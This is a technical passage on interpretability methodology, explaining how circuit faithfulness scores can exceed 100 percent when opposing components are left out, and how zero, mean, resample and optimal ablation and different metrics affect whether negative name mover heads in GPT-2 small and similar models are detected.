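Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a naive one that has no negative name movers or backups. The naive circuit has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit: three name movers, four S-inhibition heads, two previous-token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads. Yet its gap is 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit.

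The small gap looks like the cancellation in the ledger. The full circuit without its two negative heads scores 4.07. The naive circuit also leaves out eight backup heads, two induction heads and one duplicate-token head, and it scores within 0.1 of 3.56. If both results come from the same set-up, leaving out those 11 heads must lower the score by 0.4 to 0.6, which undoes most or all of the overshoot. The published gap has no sign, so the naive circuit could score 3.46 or 3.66.

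Faithfulness alone would favour the naive circuit on size and on accuracy. To see what it misses, Wang and colleagues used a further test, completeness, which compares model and circuit after removing the same heads from both. For every set *K* of circuit heads, the incompleteness score should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

"Interpretability in the Wild" gives the example of a model that contains two identical sub-circuits and succeeds if either one works. A circuit that includes only one of them is perfectly faithful. If *K* is that whole sub-circuit, removing *K* leaves nothing of the circuit. The model still succeeds using the other sub-circuit, so the two scores differ.

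When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or a whole class at a time, from both the model and the naive circuit, the model kept a much higher score. The naive circuit lacks the backup heads, which explains at least part of the gap. It also lacks the negative heads, and this probably contributes too, because their self-repair raises only the model's score.

### What completeness can miss

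The completeness test was designed to address redundancy, and it catches omissions that cancel out only if the omitted components' contributions change when other components are removed. If contributions simply add up, removing *K* from both the model and the circuit changes their scores by the same amount. The difference between the scores is still the sum of the omitted contributions, whichever set *K* is. For the circuit of heads A and B, that sum is zero, so the circuit would pass every completeness test even though it lacks C, D and E.

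This changes when opposing heads respond to what other heads do. Suppose *K* consists of A and B. Removing them reduces the circuit's score to zero. In the full model, C still adds 1.0 and everything else adds 0.5, while D and E have lost most of the signal they were suppressing. If their opposition shrinks in proportion, from 1.5 to about 0.33, the model scores about 1.17. The gap between the model and the circuit is then about 1.17, whereas the faithfulness test showed no gap. Neither test would detect an opposing component that wrote the same amount regardless of the other heads.

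Another limit is the computation required. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried only a few: ten random sets, each head class, and ten sets from a greedy search that built *K* one head at a time. The random sets and head classes gave small incompleteness scores for the full circuit, but the greedy search found scores as high as 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original logit difference. Under the greedy search, the full circuit was about as incomplete as the naive one.

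The damaging sets mix several classes of heads and are hard to interpret. One consists of 10.7, induction head 5.5 and both previous-token heads. Wang and colleagues list four sets for the full circuit, and leave the reason for future work. Three of the four include 10.7, and two of those three also include 11.10. Including the opposing heads in the circuit evidently didn't ensure that it would behave like the model when other heads were missing.

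### Shifted baselines and small denominators

A circuit can score above 100 percent because it omits opposing components. It can also do so when it includes all of them, if the values that replace the complement favour the right answer. In the ledger, suppose that ablating "everything else" makes it contribute +1.5 instead of zero. The circuit with all five heads then scores 3.0 + 1.5 = 4.5, or 129 percent of the model's 3.5.

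Subtracting the empty circuit does not correct this. The empty circuit now scores 1.5, and the normalised score is

$$\frac{4.5 - 1.5}{3.5 - 1.5} = 150\%$$

The subtraction removes the artificial 1.5 from the circuit's score. But it also takes 1.5 from the full model's score, which never included that contribution because nothing in the full model was ablated, so the overshoot grows. A researcher can check for a shifted baseline by reporting the empty circuit's score separately and by scoring random circuits of the same size. If random circuits also score high, the replacement values are a more likely cause than the chosen components.

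A small denominator magnifies any difference between the circuit's score and the model's. If the full model scores 0.4 and the empty circuit 0.3, a circuit at 0.65 gets a normalised score of 350 percent, although it exceeds the model by only 0.25. The same excess over a model at 3.5, with an empty circuit at zero, would give 107 percent. When researchers compute a ratio for each prompt and then average the ratios, a few prompts with denominators near zero can dominate the average. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the scores of the circuit, the full model and the empty circuit.

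These causes can occur together, but only leaving out components that work against the task concerns which components the circuit includes. To confirm this cause, a researcher can restore the omitted components in groups and see which group brings the score back down.

### A garden-path circuit at 348 percent

Hanna and Mueller reported a score far above 100 percent in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (December 2024), a study of sentences that mislead the reader about their structure. For example, "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, which means that the politician signed the bill, or with "was", which means that "the bill" begins a new clause. The metric was the model's preference for the first reading over the second. They describe it as a difference of probabilities in the main text and as a difference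 of logits in the definition of faithfulness.

Hanna and Mueller's circuits for Pythia-70m, a very small open model, consist of sparse autoencoder features instead of heads. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Hanna and Mueller kept the features with the largest estimated effects, set the rest to zero, and averaged the normalised score over prompts.

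A circuit of 65 features for sentences like the one about the politician had a faithfulness of 3.48. Another circuit, with 155 features, had a faithfulness of only 0.20. It covered sentences such as "The guitarist knew the song", where "the song" may be what the guitarist knew or the subject of a new clause. Hanna and Mueller take a score far above or below 1 as a sign that the circuit lacks important features, and report that getting near 1 took many hundreds of features. They therefore claim to have found only some of the most influential parts of the mechanism.

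Leaving out opposing features could produce a score like 3.48. The 65-feature circuit contains features for both readings, but the features below the cut-off could still favour the second reading on balance. The model's preference on an ambiguous sentence may also be slight, which would make the denominator small on some prompts. The score alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Neither reading is correct in this task, so which features count as opposing depends only on the order in which the researcher writes the subtraction.

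### A circuit for in-context learning that beats its model

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives stronger evidence that a circuit can score above 100 percent because it leaves out components that work against the task. The prompts list short sentences, each followed by a label for its class, such as "foo" for pleasant and "bar" for unpleasant. The model then has to label a new sentence. The score is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, which equals the logit difference when each label is a single token.

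Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, has heads that find and copy the matching label. It also has a group of 24 opposing heads, called brakes, that write against the label that appeared most recently. On a fresh set of prompts, removing the 24 brakes raised the margin by 1.39, nearly tripling it, while removing 24 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.22. But without the brakes, the model tends to choose whichever label came last, so they have a use that the average margin does not reflect.

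To test faithfulness, Gao and Gao kept the circuit's heads at the last position of the prompt and resample-ablated the other heads there. All earlier positions ran as normal, which left the information stored at the labels intact, so the test covers only how the model reads out the answer. They report changes from the intact model, and the scores below add those changes to the intact model's margins.

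| Heads kept at the last position | Margin with labels such as "foo" and "bar" | Margin with rare made-up words as labels |
|---|---|---|
| All heads (intact model) | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| Earlier circuit of 79 heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Final circuit of 189 heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| Random set, as a control for the final circuit | −0.09 | 0.16 |
| No heads | −0.14 | 0.19 |

The final circuit reaches 262 percent of the intact margin on the first kind of label and 211 percent on the second. Subtracting the no-heads margin changes these scores to 229 and 233 percent. The denominators are modest, but the circuit's margin exceeds the intact one by a large amount, 0.89 and 1.26 respectively. Random sets of heads gave margins close to the empty circuit's, so removing many heads does not by itself raise the margin, and the replacement values do not supply the answer.

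The final circuit scores high because it leaves out many heads that, on balance, act as brakes. These heads are separate from the 24 brakes, which both circuits include. Gao and Gao showed this braking effect by removing the omitted heads one band of layers at a time. Removing those in layers 20–27 raised the two margins by 0.40 and 0.99, and removing those in layers 28–35 raised them by 0.35 and 0.65. Only the omitted heads in layers 0–19 had been helping, and removing them lowered the margins by 0.07 and 0.17. These changes do not quite add up to the total excess, which suggests that the bands interact.

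The way the circuit was built may have contributed. Most of its heads were added after a search on prompts that used meaningful words as labels. In layers 16–27, that search picked 73 heads that each lowered the margin by more than 0.03 when removed. Such a rule adds heads that help the task and leaves out those that work against it, which should raise the score. Hanna and colleagues avoided this kind of rule in 2024 by choosing edges by the absolute size of their effect. They noted that choosing the highest signed scores would give a better-performing circuit but discard components with important negative effects.

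Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing what remains in those layers no longer hurts performance. But the final circuit of 189 heads is less faithful by the absolute gap, with gaps of 0.89 and 1.26, compared with 0.28 and 0.47 for the earlier circuit of 79 heads. The 189 heads are enough to produce the right label at the last position, but they do not reproduce how strongly the model prefers it. Hanna and Mueller took their overshoot as evidence of missing features, and the same interpretation would apply here to the unnamed late heads.

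The overshoot also appears in other models, but its size varies. A 122-head circuit in SmolLM3-3B exceeded the intact margins by 0.87 and 1.01, and a 163-head circuit in Llama-3.2-3B exceeded them by 0.03 and 0.75.

An experiment with meaningful labels shows how much the omitted heads can matter. Gao and Gao used words such as "animal" and "food" as labels, once with their normal meanings and once swapped, so that the examples in the swapped prompt contradicted the words. They used the margins from the two cases to calculate how much of the model's preference followed the examples and how much followed the meaning of the words. In the intact Qwen model, the examples accounted for 2.87 and the meaning of the words for 2.52. When they kept only the 189 heads and mean-ablated the others, the first part rose by 0.97 and the second by 2.8.

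With natural labels the two parts add up, so the margin rises from about 5.4 in the full model to about 9.2 in the circuit, or 170 percent. With exchanged labels they work against each other, and the margin falls from about +0.35 to about −1.5, so the circuit would, on average, give the wrong label the higher logit. The circuit leaves out some late heads that reduce the effect of the words' ordinary meaning in the full model.

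## What zero, mean and resample ablation put in an opposing component's place

Every ablation puts some value where a component's output used to be, and the measured effect is the difference between the two. The replacement is therefore half of the measurement. On the name task, if the final scale stays fixed and later components do not respond, ablating component *c* changes the logit difference by

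$$\Delta_c = \frac{1}{S}\langle \tilde{o}_c - o_c,\ u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}} \rangle$$

where *o_c* is the component's output on the prompt and *õ_c* is the value that replaces it. If an opposing component contributes −0.8 and its replacement contributes *r*, the score changes by *r* + 0.8. The score rises only if *r* is above −0.8. A replacement that opposes the task as much as the original hides the component, and one that opposes it more makes the component look helpful.

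### A head that lowers one name by 0.8

This example uses an idealised head that attends to the name the model is about to predict, lowers that name's logit by 0.8, and does nothing else. On "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it lowers the logit of "Mary" and so contributes −0.8 to the logit difference. The table gives the result for six replacements.

| Replacement for the head's output | What the replacement does | Its contribution | Change in logit difference |
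|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Nothing | 0 | +0.8 |
| Mean over prompts with unrelated names | Lowers many names very slightly | About 0 | About +0.8 |
| Output on one prompt with unrelated names | Lowers some other name, such as "Alice", by 0.8 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Output on the prompt with the roles swapped ("… Mary gave a drink to") | Lowers "John" by 0.8 | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| Output on the prompt with the first two names in the other order ("When John and Mary … John gave a drink to") | Lowers "Mary" by 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
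| Mean over prompts on which the answer is always "Mary" | Lowers "Mary" by 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

The first three replacements give the same logit difference because it covers only two names, but they are still different interventions. The output from the "Alice" prompt makes "Alice" less likely, and a score based on all the model's predictions would reflect that.

With the roles swapped, the head suppresses the wrong name, which helps the task. Half of the 1.6 comes from removing the opposition to "Mary" and half from adding opposition to "John", so a researcher who reads 1.6 as the strength of the head's opposition overstates it by a factor of two.

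The same doubling affects faithfulness. Suppose the full model scores 3.5 and a circuit leaves out only this head. With any of the first three replacements the circuit scores 4.3, or 123 percent of the model's score. With the role-swapped output it scores 5.1, or 146 percent. Subtracting the empty circuit's score can correct for this. If every component's contribution changes sign when the roles change, the empty circuit scores −3.5, and the normalised score is

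$$\frac{5.1 - (-3.5)}{3.5 - (-3.5)} = 123\%$$

The swap has doubled the denominator as well as the head's effect.

### Zero ablation

Zero ablation deletes everything a component writes, including any part that is the same on every prompt. That constant part can matter a lot, because later components may have come to rely on it during training as they would on a fixed bias. Wang and colleagues suggested in 2022 that this might explain their noisy results from zero ablation. They also noted that zero is arbitrary, since nothing in training makes it mean "no information".

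Suppose the idealised head also writes a fixed vector on every prompt. The vector favours neither name, but a later helping head contributes 1.0 less without it.

| Ablation | Effect of losing the name suppression | Effect of losing the fixed vector | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | +0.8 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Mean, over prompts with unrelated names | +0.8 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Resample, from a prompt with unrelated names | +0.8 | 0 | +0.8 |

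Under zero ablation, the head now looks slightly helpful. The −0.2 correctly measures the effect of the head writing nothing, but it combines two effects, only one of which concerns the names. A circuit without the head would score 94 percent under zero ablation and 123 percent under mean ablation. The 94 percent looks like a good result, but only because the effects of removing an opposing head and damaging a helping head nearly cancel.

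Testing a whole circuit with zero ablation removes the constant parts of many components at once. The name circuit, for example, leaves out 118 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (December 2024) warns that because all components share one residual stream, zeroing an irrelevant component can give relevant later ones an input unlike any they normally receive. In its experiments, circuits needed more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

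However, zero ablation does not always lower a circuit's score. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) measured how much of a model's accuracy survived when only a chosen set of attention heads stayed active. Replacing the other heads with zeros gave more varied results than replacing them with means. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one comparison set of heads kept much of the accuracy when it ran alone, but removing it from the full model did much less harm than removing the proposed circuit. The paper suggests that the cause is either redundancy or the removal of heads that had been interfering. Interfering heads are effectively opposing components, and by the arithmetic above, replacing them with means could also raise the score.

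### Mean ablation

Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the reference prompts and averages out whatever varies, so the choice of prompts determines what it deletes. Wang and colleagues wanted to remove the information that identifies the right name but keep the signal that the model should output some name. They therefore averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, which have the grammar of the task but no right answer.

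"Interpretability in the Wild" avoids averaging over the task's own prompts because they all repeat a name, so the average would still contain the signal that a name has occurred twice. The circuit could then leave out the heads that detect the repetition and perform almost as well. The paper also computes a separate mean for each sentence template, because the word at a given position may be a verb in one template and a noun in another.

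Mean ablation can miss a head's opposition if it is the same on every prompt. Suppose the right answer to every question in a yes-or-no set is "yes", and a head lowers the "yes" logit by 0.8 on all of them. The head's mean output over these questions includes the full 0.8 reduction, so replacing its output with the mean changes nothing. Zero ablation would remove the reduction and so reveal it. Mean ablation doesn't have this problem with the negative name mover heads, because the name they suppress changes from prompt to prompt.

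The component may also never produce its average output. The idealised head lowers one name by 0.8 on each prompt. If the prompts predict 100 different names equally often, its mean output lowers each name by 0.008, a much weaker signal than any real output. This would barely affect later components that respond in proportion to their input, but it could make those that switch on above a threshold behave in ways that no real prompt causes.

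*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation but repeats three objections to it from a 2022 work: it can put the model in an unfamiliar state in an unprincipled way, it can have unpredictable effects on performance, and it removes variation that the model may need. Causal scrubbing, a stricter alternative, replaces activations with real ones that should make no difference if the proposed explanation is right. In early results, even one part of that test was much harder to pass than mean ablation.

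### Resample ablation

Resample ablation inserts an output that the component produced on another prompt, so the value is realistic in itself but carries information about that other prompt. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways any replacement can harm a model's performance. Deletion removes information about the current prompt, while spoofing inserts false information, which can make the model process the prompt as a different one or leave it with a combination of signals that did not occur in training.

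Using the role-swapped prompt is a clear case of spoofing, because the head's new output is correct for a prompt whose answer is John. False information of this kind increases both the measured loss from ablating a helping component and the measured gain from ablating an opposing one.

An opposing head that stays in the circuit is also affected by the values that replace other components. Suppose a name mover adds 2.0 to the logit difference and the opposing head responds by subtracting 0.8, for a total of 1.2. Replacing the name mover's output with zeros, or with its output on a prompt with unrelated names, reduces its contribution to 0. The opposing head then has nothing to suppress, so the total falls by 1.2, to 0. If the role-swapped output is used instead, the name mover contributes −2.0 and the opposing head, now suppressing "John", contributes about +0.8, so the total falls by 2.4,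 to −1.2. Head 10.7 responded much like this when Ahmad and colleagues weakened and then reversed the name movers' signal.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows how much mean and resample ablation can differ. In its sports-facts task, Pythia-2.8B has to name the sport of an athlete who plays football, basketball or baseball. Mean-ablating the whole model left an accuracy of about 33 percent, the same as guessing among the three sports. Resample ablation left 0 percent, because the prompt that supplied the replacement activations always named an athlete from a different sport, so the model confidently gave that athlete's sport.

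The proposed circuit also scored 0 percent under resample ablation. Miller and colleagues do not take this as a refutation, because the original researchers wanted to find where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have a full circuit. A score of 0 percent would be far worse than guessing under mean ablation, but under resample ablation, which substitutes outputs from a prompt about another sport, the fully ablated model also scores 0 percent.

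Resampling can also limit which components an experiment finds, since it only traces differences between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish the two people but misses components that establish that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing on both prompts.

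In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that the heads they detected depended on which names they replaced. They applied denoising to GPT-2 small, one head at a time, and measured how much of the logit difference it restored. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary", they detected three S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they instead replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with unrelated names, they detected all three name movers and both negative name mover heads, but no S-inhibition heads or any others.

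### Gaussian noise and the sign of head 0.10

Some researchers corrupt the first prompt with random noise instead of using a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared this with token swaps. They added noise to the embedding of the second "John", scaled to three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, and again restored one head at a time over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean effect across heads.

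Noise and swaps identified different heads on every metric. When the metric was the probability of the correct name, for example, swaps detected one name mover and three S-inhibition heads. Noise detected no name movers, two S-inhibition heads, and a duplicate-token head that swaps did not detect.

Noise also made head 0.10 appear to hurt the task. In a clean run, this duplicate-token head helps by attending from the second "John" to the first. Yet when Zhang and Nanda restored its clean output in the noised run, performance got worse, most clearly when measured by probability or KL divergence. This did not happen when they swapped tokens instead of adding noise. They found that noise had largely removed the head's usual attention pattern, and they suspect that noise disrupts early layers most. Head 0.10 is in layer 0, so it reads the noised embedding directly.

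The name movers, which come later in the circuit, show the same kind of disruption. In clean runs, an average of 58 percent of their attention went to "Mary". After the token swap they behaved as usual, with the names' roles exchanged. Under noise their attention was split between the two names, with 26 percent on "Mary" and 21 percent on the first "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean values recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (104 percent) but only 49 percent of it after noise. So noise not only hid which name occurred twice but also interfered with the components that use this information.

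Noise also flagged more opposing heads than token swaps did on other tasks. One task asks GPT-2 small to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Using logit difference, Zhang and Nanda found five helping heads with either method, but noise also flagged three opposing heads while the token swap flagged none. One of the three, head 6.1, counted as helping when they used probability instead. In a small model that completes Python documentation, noise flagged four opposing heads at the last position. Some of these heads may really oppose the task, since nobody has independently established what they all do. But given the error on head 0.10, an opposing score that appears only under noise is weak evidence that a head opposes the task.

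Noise exaggerates only some effects. It gave peaks two to five times as high as token swaps on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, but swaps gave the sharper peaks on addition and subtraction in another model. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps whenever a suitable replacement token exists. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda reported that noise was no longer used often, partly because it sometimes fails to corrupt the prompt. A model can still give the right answer with slightly less noise than the original method used.

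### A compiled model with two correct circuits

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so it is hard to tell whether an ablation gives the wrong answer. Miller and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. Their X-Proportion model reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w", the correct output is 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4.

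One connection runs from the input to the attention head in the second layer. The head uses this connection only for the position of each letter, which the program needs. But these positions are the same in every string, since the first letter is always in position one, the second is always in position two, and so on.

- Resample ablation replaces the connection's value with its value on another string. The position information is identical, the output stays the same, and the circuit does not need the connection.
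- Zero ablation deletes the position information. The output changes, and the circuit needs the connection.

A 2023 benchmark counted the connection as part of the true circuit, which is correct for zero ablation, but the three automatic search methods it tested all used resample ablation or an approximation to it. None of them fully recovered the benchmark's circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods so that all three worked on connections, then graded them against the circuit that resample ablation requires. All three recovered it perfectly.

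Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts is not enough to define a best circuit, and write that "the ablation partly determines the task." By choosing an ablation, the researcher decides whether working out positions is part of the X-Proportion task. For the name task, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if it should only cover which name to output once that decision is made.

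The compiled model is tiny and follows its program exactly, so it cannot show how often this matters in practice, but it does prove that two ablations can require different circuits even when both measurements are correct. Similarly, the result for the idealised head with a fixed vector depends on how the task is defined. Zero ablation correctly scores the idealised head as slightly helpful if the task includes whatever the fixed vector does for the later head, but the idealised head opposes the task if it is only to choose between two names.

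### Choosing the least harmful constant

Li and Janson looked for a replacement that avoids an arbitrary choice. Optimal ablation sets a component *A* to whichever constant keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_A(x, a),\ M(x))\big]$$

Here *M(x)* is the full model's prediction on prompt *x*, *M_A(x, a)* is its prediction with *A* fixed at *a*, and *L* measures how far apart the two are. No replacement chosen without looking at the prompt can give a lower average loss than the best constant. Zeros and means are constants, and the expected loss from resampling from a random prompt is an average of the losses from many constants, which can't be lower than the loss from the best one. The best constant contains no information about the prompt, so any extra loss under the other methods must come from spoofing.

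The table shows a 2024 comparison of the methods on the name task, covering every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small. "Random prompt" means another prompt from the task, and "matched prompt" means the same sentence with unrelated names.

| Replacement | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under this method (median component) | Agreement with the matched-prompt ranking of components (1 = identical order) |
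|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 11% | 0.59 |
| Output on a random prompt | 18% | 0.83 |
| Mean | 33% | 0.83 |
| Output on a matched prompt | 89% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.91 |

For the typical component, then, about nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation came from the zeros rather than the missing information. Matched prompts did almost as well as the optimal constant for single components, but the gap was wider for circuits. With 1,000 connections kept, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32 percent lower than with matched prompts, 62 percent lower than with means and 88 percent lower than with random prompts.

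These losses measure distance from the full model's predictions, so removing an opposing head counts as harm even if it raises the logit difference. The method therefore ranks opposing components by importance without showing that they oppose the task. It may also understate their importance. No constant can selectively lower the right name's logit on every prompt, because the right name changes, but a constant could make the model less confident in some other way. For example, it could lengthen the residual stream vector so that the final rescaling shrinks all the logits. The search would tend to select such a constant because it brings the ablated model's predictions closer to the original's. This is an inference from the definition, which Li and Janson did not test.

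They concede that the optimal constant might activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many dormant mechanisms. The backup name mover heads make that argument less convincing for the name task.

### Current practice and the case for each method

Researchers have not settled on one replacement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value but uses it for the main experiments, then repeats them with means over corrupted prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) resamples the connections outside the circuit. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) takes the mean at each position over a separate set of sums. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also uses means, but its formulas use the same dataset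 for the means and the scores. Wang and colleagues' reasoning implies that such a mean keeps any information that all the task's prompts share.

A head's measured effect depends on which other heads are ablated, as well as on the replacement value. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's heads in two ways and checked how highly each ranking placed the eight backup name movers. Their measure is 0.5 for a random order and 1 when every backup comes first. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.603, while ranking them by how much that effect grew once the three name movers were ablated scored 0.941. Both rankings used zero ablation, so the improvement did not come from a different replacement value.

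In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), the choice of replacement did not change accuracy. The model saw sums whose answers were all one too high and had to continue the pattern. Ablating the heads responsible made it give the ordinary sum every time, whether the replacement was zeros, means or outputs matched to the individual prompt. The conclusion about these heads is therefore robust, but the size of their effect on the logits could still vary between methods, because accuracy cannot show further differences once it reaches 0 or 100 percent.

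Heimersheim and Nanda make the general case for corrupted prompts, which let a researcher change one property of the prompt while holding the others fixed, and which tend to disturb the model less than zero or mean ablation. They advise making small changes to the prompt when exploring a model, to narrow down what each component tracks, and varying everything the circuit is supposed to handle when confirming a finished circuit. Mean ablation, however, does not require a good partner for every prompt, and "Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" reports that it leads to much more complete circuits than patching between prompts.

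For an opposing head on the name task, ablations that use prompts with unrelated names are the easiest to interpret, whether the researcher takes a mean over the prompts or resamples from one. Both methods remove the head's opposition to "Mary" without adding opposition to "John", and keep the constant part of its output. Role-swapped prompts are better for studying what makes the head choose one name over the other, if the researcher accounts for the doubled effect.

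A researcher can also apply several methods to the same components and report how much the results differ. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this for fixed sets of heads, testing them by removal and by patching in both directions. It treats the spread in results as a property of the reported effect and does not assume that one circuit will be right under every method. For an opposing component, this comparison would show whether its sign holds under every reasonable replacement or depends on a single way of corrupting the prompt, as the sign of head 0.10 does.

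## Which metrics and rankings find opposing components

Whether researchers find an opposing component also depends on the output metric they measure when they change a component, and on the rule they use to turn many such measurements into a circuit. The usual metrics are the logit difference, the probability of the right answer, and the KL divergence from the full model's predictions.

### One change in a logit, seen through three metrics

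Suppose a head lowers Mary's logit by 1 and leaves every other logit alone. The logit difference falls by 1, whatever it was before. The change in Mary's probability depends on where it started. If that probability is *p* and her logit changes by *δ*, the new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\delta}}$$

| Starting probability of "Mary" | Change if her logit falls by 1 | Change if her logit rises by 1 |
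|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.0003 | +0.0009 |
| 0.03 | −0.019 | +0.048 |
| 0.13 | −0.078 | +0.159 |
| 0.49 | −0.229 | +0.233 |
| 0.99 | −0.017 | +0.006 |

Denoising starts from a corrupted run, where "Mary" usually has a low probability. Restoring an opposing head can lower that probability only slightly, while restoring an equally strong helping head raises it by more. Noising has the same bias when "Mary" starts with a high probability. At a starting probability of 0.99, removing the opposing head adds only 0.006, while removing the helping head subtracts 0.017. In both cases, probability tends to understate opposing components relative to helping ones.

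KL divergence compares all the model's predictions with the original ones. If only Mary's logit changes, the divergence from the original predictions is

$$D = \ln\left(1 - p + p\,e^{\delta}\right) - p\,\delta$$

At *p* = 0.49, a change of 1 in either direction gives a divergence of about 0.12, so ablating a helping head and ablating an opposing head of the same strength give about the same divergence. The divergence also shrinks quickly for weak components. Halving the change to 0.5 cuts the divergence to about a quarter, or 0.03.

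In denoising, the divergence has a kind of sign, because restoring a component's output can move the predictions towards the clean run or further away from it. A negative result means that restoring the output made the predictions less like the clean run's. This often coincides with opposing the task, but it is a different property.

### How often each metric detects heads 10.7 and 11.10

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda tested all three metrics on GPT-2 small, using the same cut-off of two standard deviations to detect heads. The table shows which of the two negative name mover heads each metric detected.

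| Corruption | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | Both | 10.7 only | Both |
| Noise on the second "John" | Both | Both | Both |
| First "John" and "Mary" become unrelated names | Both | Neither | Neither |
| Noise on the first "John" and "Mary" | Both | Neither | Neither |
| All three names become unrelated names | Both | Neither | Not reported |

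In the first row, head 11.10 went undetected because the probability of "Mary" was already close to zero. After the swap, the model gave "Mary" an average probability of 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. The mean effect across heads was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, which put the cut-off for an opposing head at −0.027. A head therefore had to remove about nine tenths of the remaining probability to be detected, and head 11.10 scored −0.022. When the same token was corrupted with noise instead, "Mary" kept a probability of 0.13 and both heads were detected.

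When all three names were unrelated, the probability of "Mary" was 0.0005, so no head could register as opposing. Zhang and Nanda conclude that probability must miss such components whenever the corruption pushes the right answer's probability close to zero, and they therefore advise against using it as a metric.

A floor cannot explain why KL divergence missed both heads in the third and fourth rows, because the divergence keeps growing as Mary's probability approaches zero. Zhang and Nanda do not give a reason. On another task, where they swapped tokens in prompts about the years of a war, head 10.7 counted as opposing by KL divergence but not by probability or logit difference. The logit difference for that task is the summed logits of all the right years minus those of all the wrong ones, so if a head lowers the logits of some years on each side, its effects can partly cancel.

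Ratios of probabilities create a different imbalance. In 2023, Stolfo and colleagues devised a measure for arithmetic problems that averages two relative changes, the rise in the right answer's probability and the fall in the wrong answer's. Zhang and Nanda found that the first ratio dominated under token swaps, because its denominator, the right answer's probability in the corrupted run, was tiny. The formula keeps both ratios at or above −1 but sets no upper limit, so a helping layer can score in the hundreds while an opposing layer can never score below −1.

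### Why a search for the highest score removes opposing heads

The choice of metric matters more when a program uses it to decide what to keep. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that starts with the whole network and prunes its connections, or edges, one at a time, working back from the output. At each edge, it substitutes the value from a corrupted prompt and runs the model. If the score gets worse by less than a threshold *τ*, ACDC removes the edge permanently.

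With the logit difference as the score to maximise, ACDC removes an edge when

$$LD(H) - LD(H_{\text{without edge}}) < \tau$$

where *H* is the part of the network that remains. Removing an edge that opposes the task raises the logit difference, so the left side is negative and the edge fails the test at every positive threshold. Conmy and colleagues accordingly found neither negative name mover head at any threshold with this metric. The algorithm would keep such an edge only if it happened to help at the moment of testing, for instance because of an interaction with edges already removed.

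ACDC normally uses KL divergence from the full model instead. Removing a strong opposing edge changes the predictions, which should raise the divergence, but ACDC keeps the edge only if the rise exceeds the threshold *τ*. At *τ* = 0.0575, ACDC returned nine heads, all in the 2022 circuit and none negative. At *τ* = 0.00398, it found connections involving the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10, in a circuit of 443 edges out of 32,923. That circuit also contained many heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

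The formula for KL divergence suggests why the threshold had to be so low. If Mary has a probability of 0.49 and removing an edge raises its logit by 0.5, the divergence is about 0.03, between the two thresholds. The true values for these heads may differ, since Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts from a single template. A low threshold also keeps any edge with a small effect on some other token, which may be why so many extra heads appeared. Some of those heads may still contribute to the task, because the 2022 circuit is incomplete.

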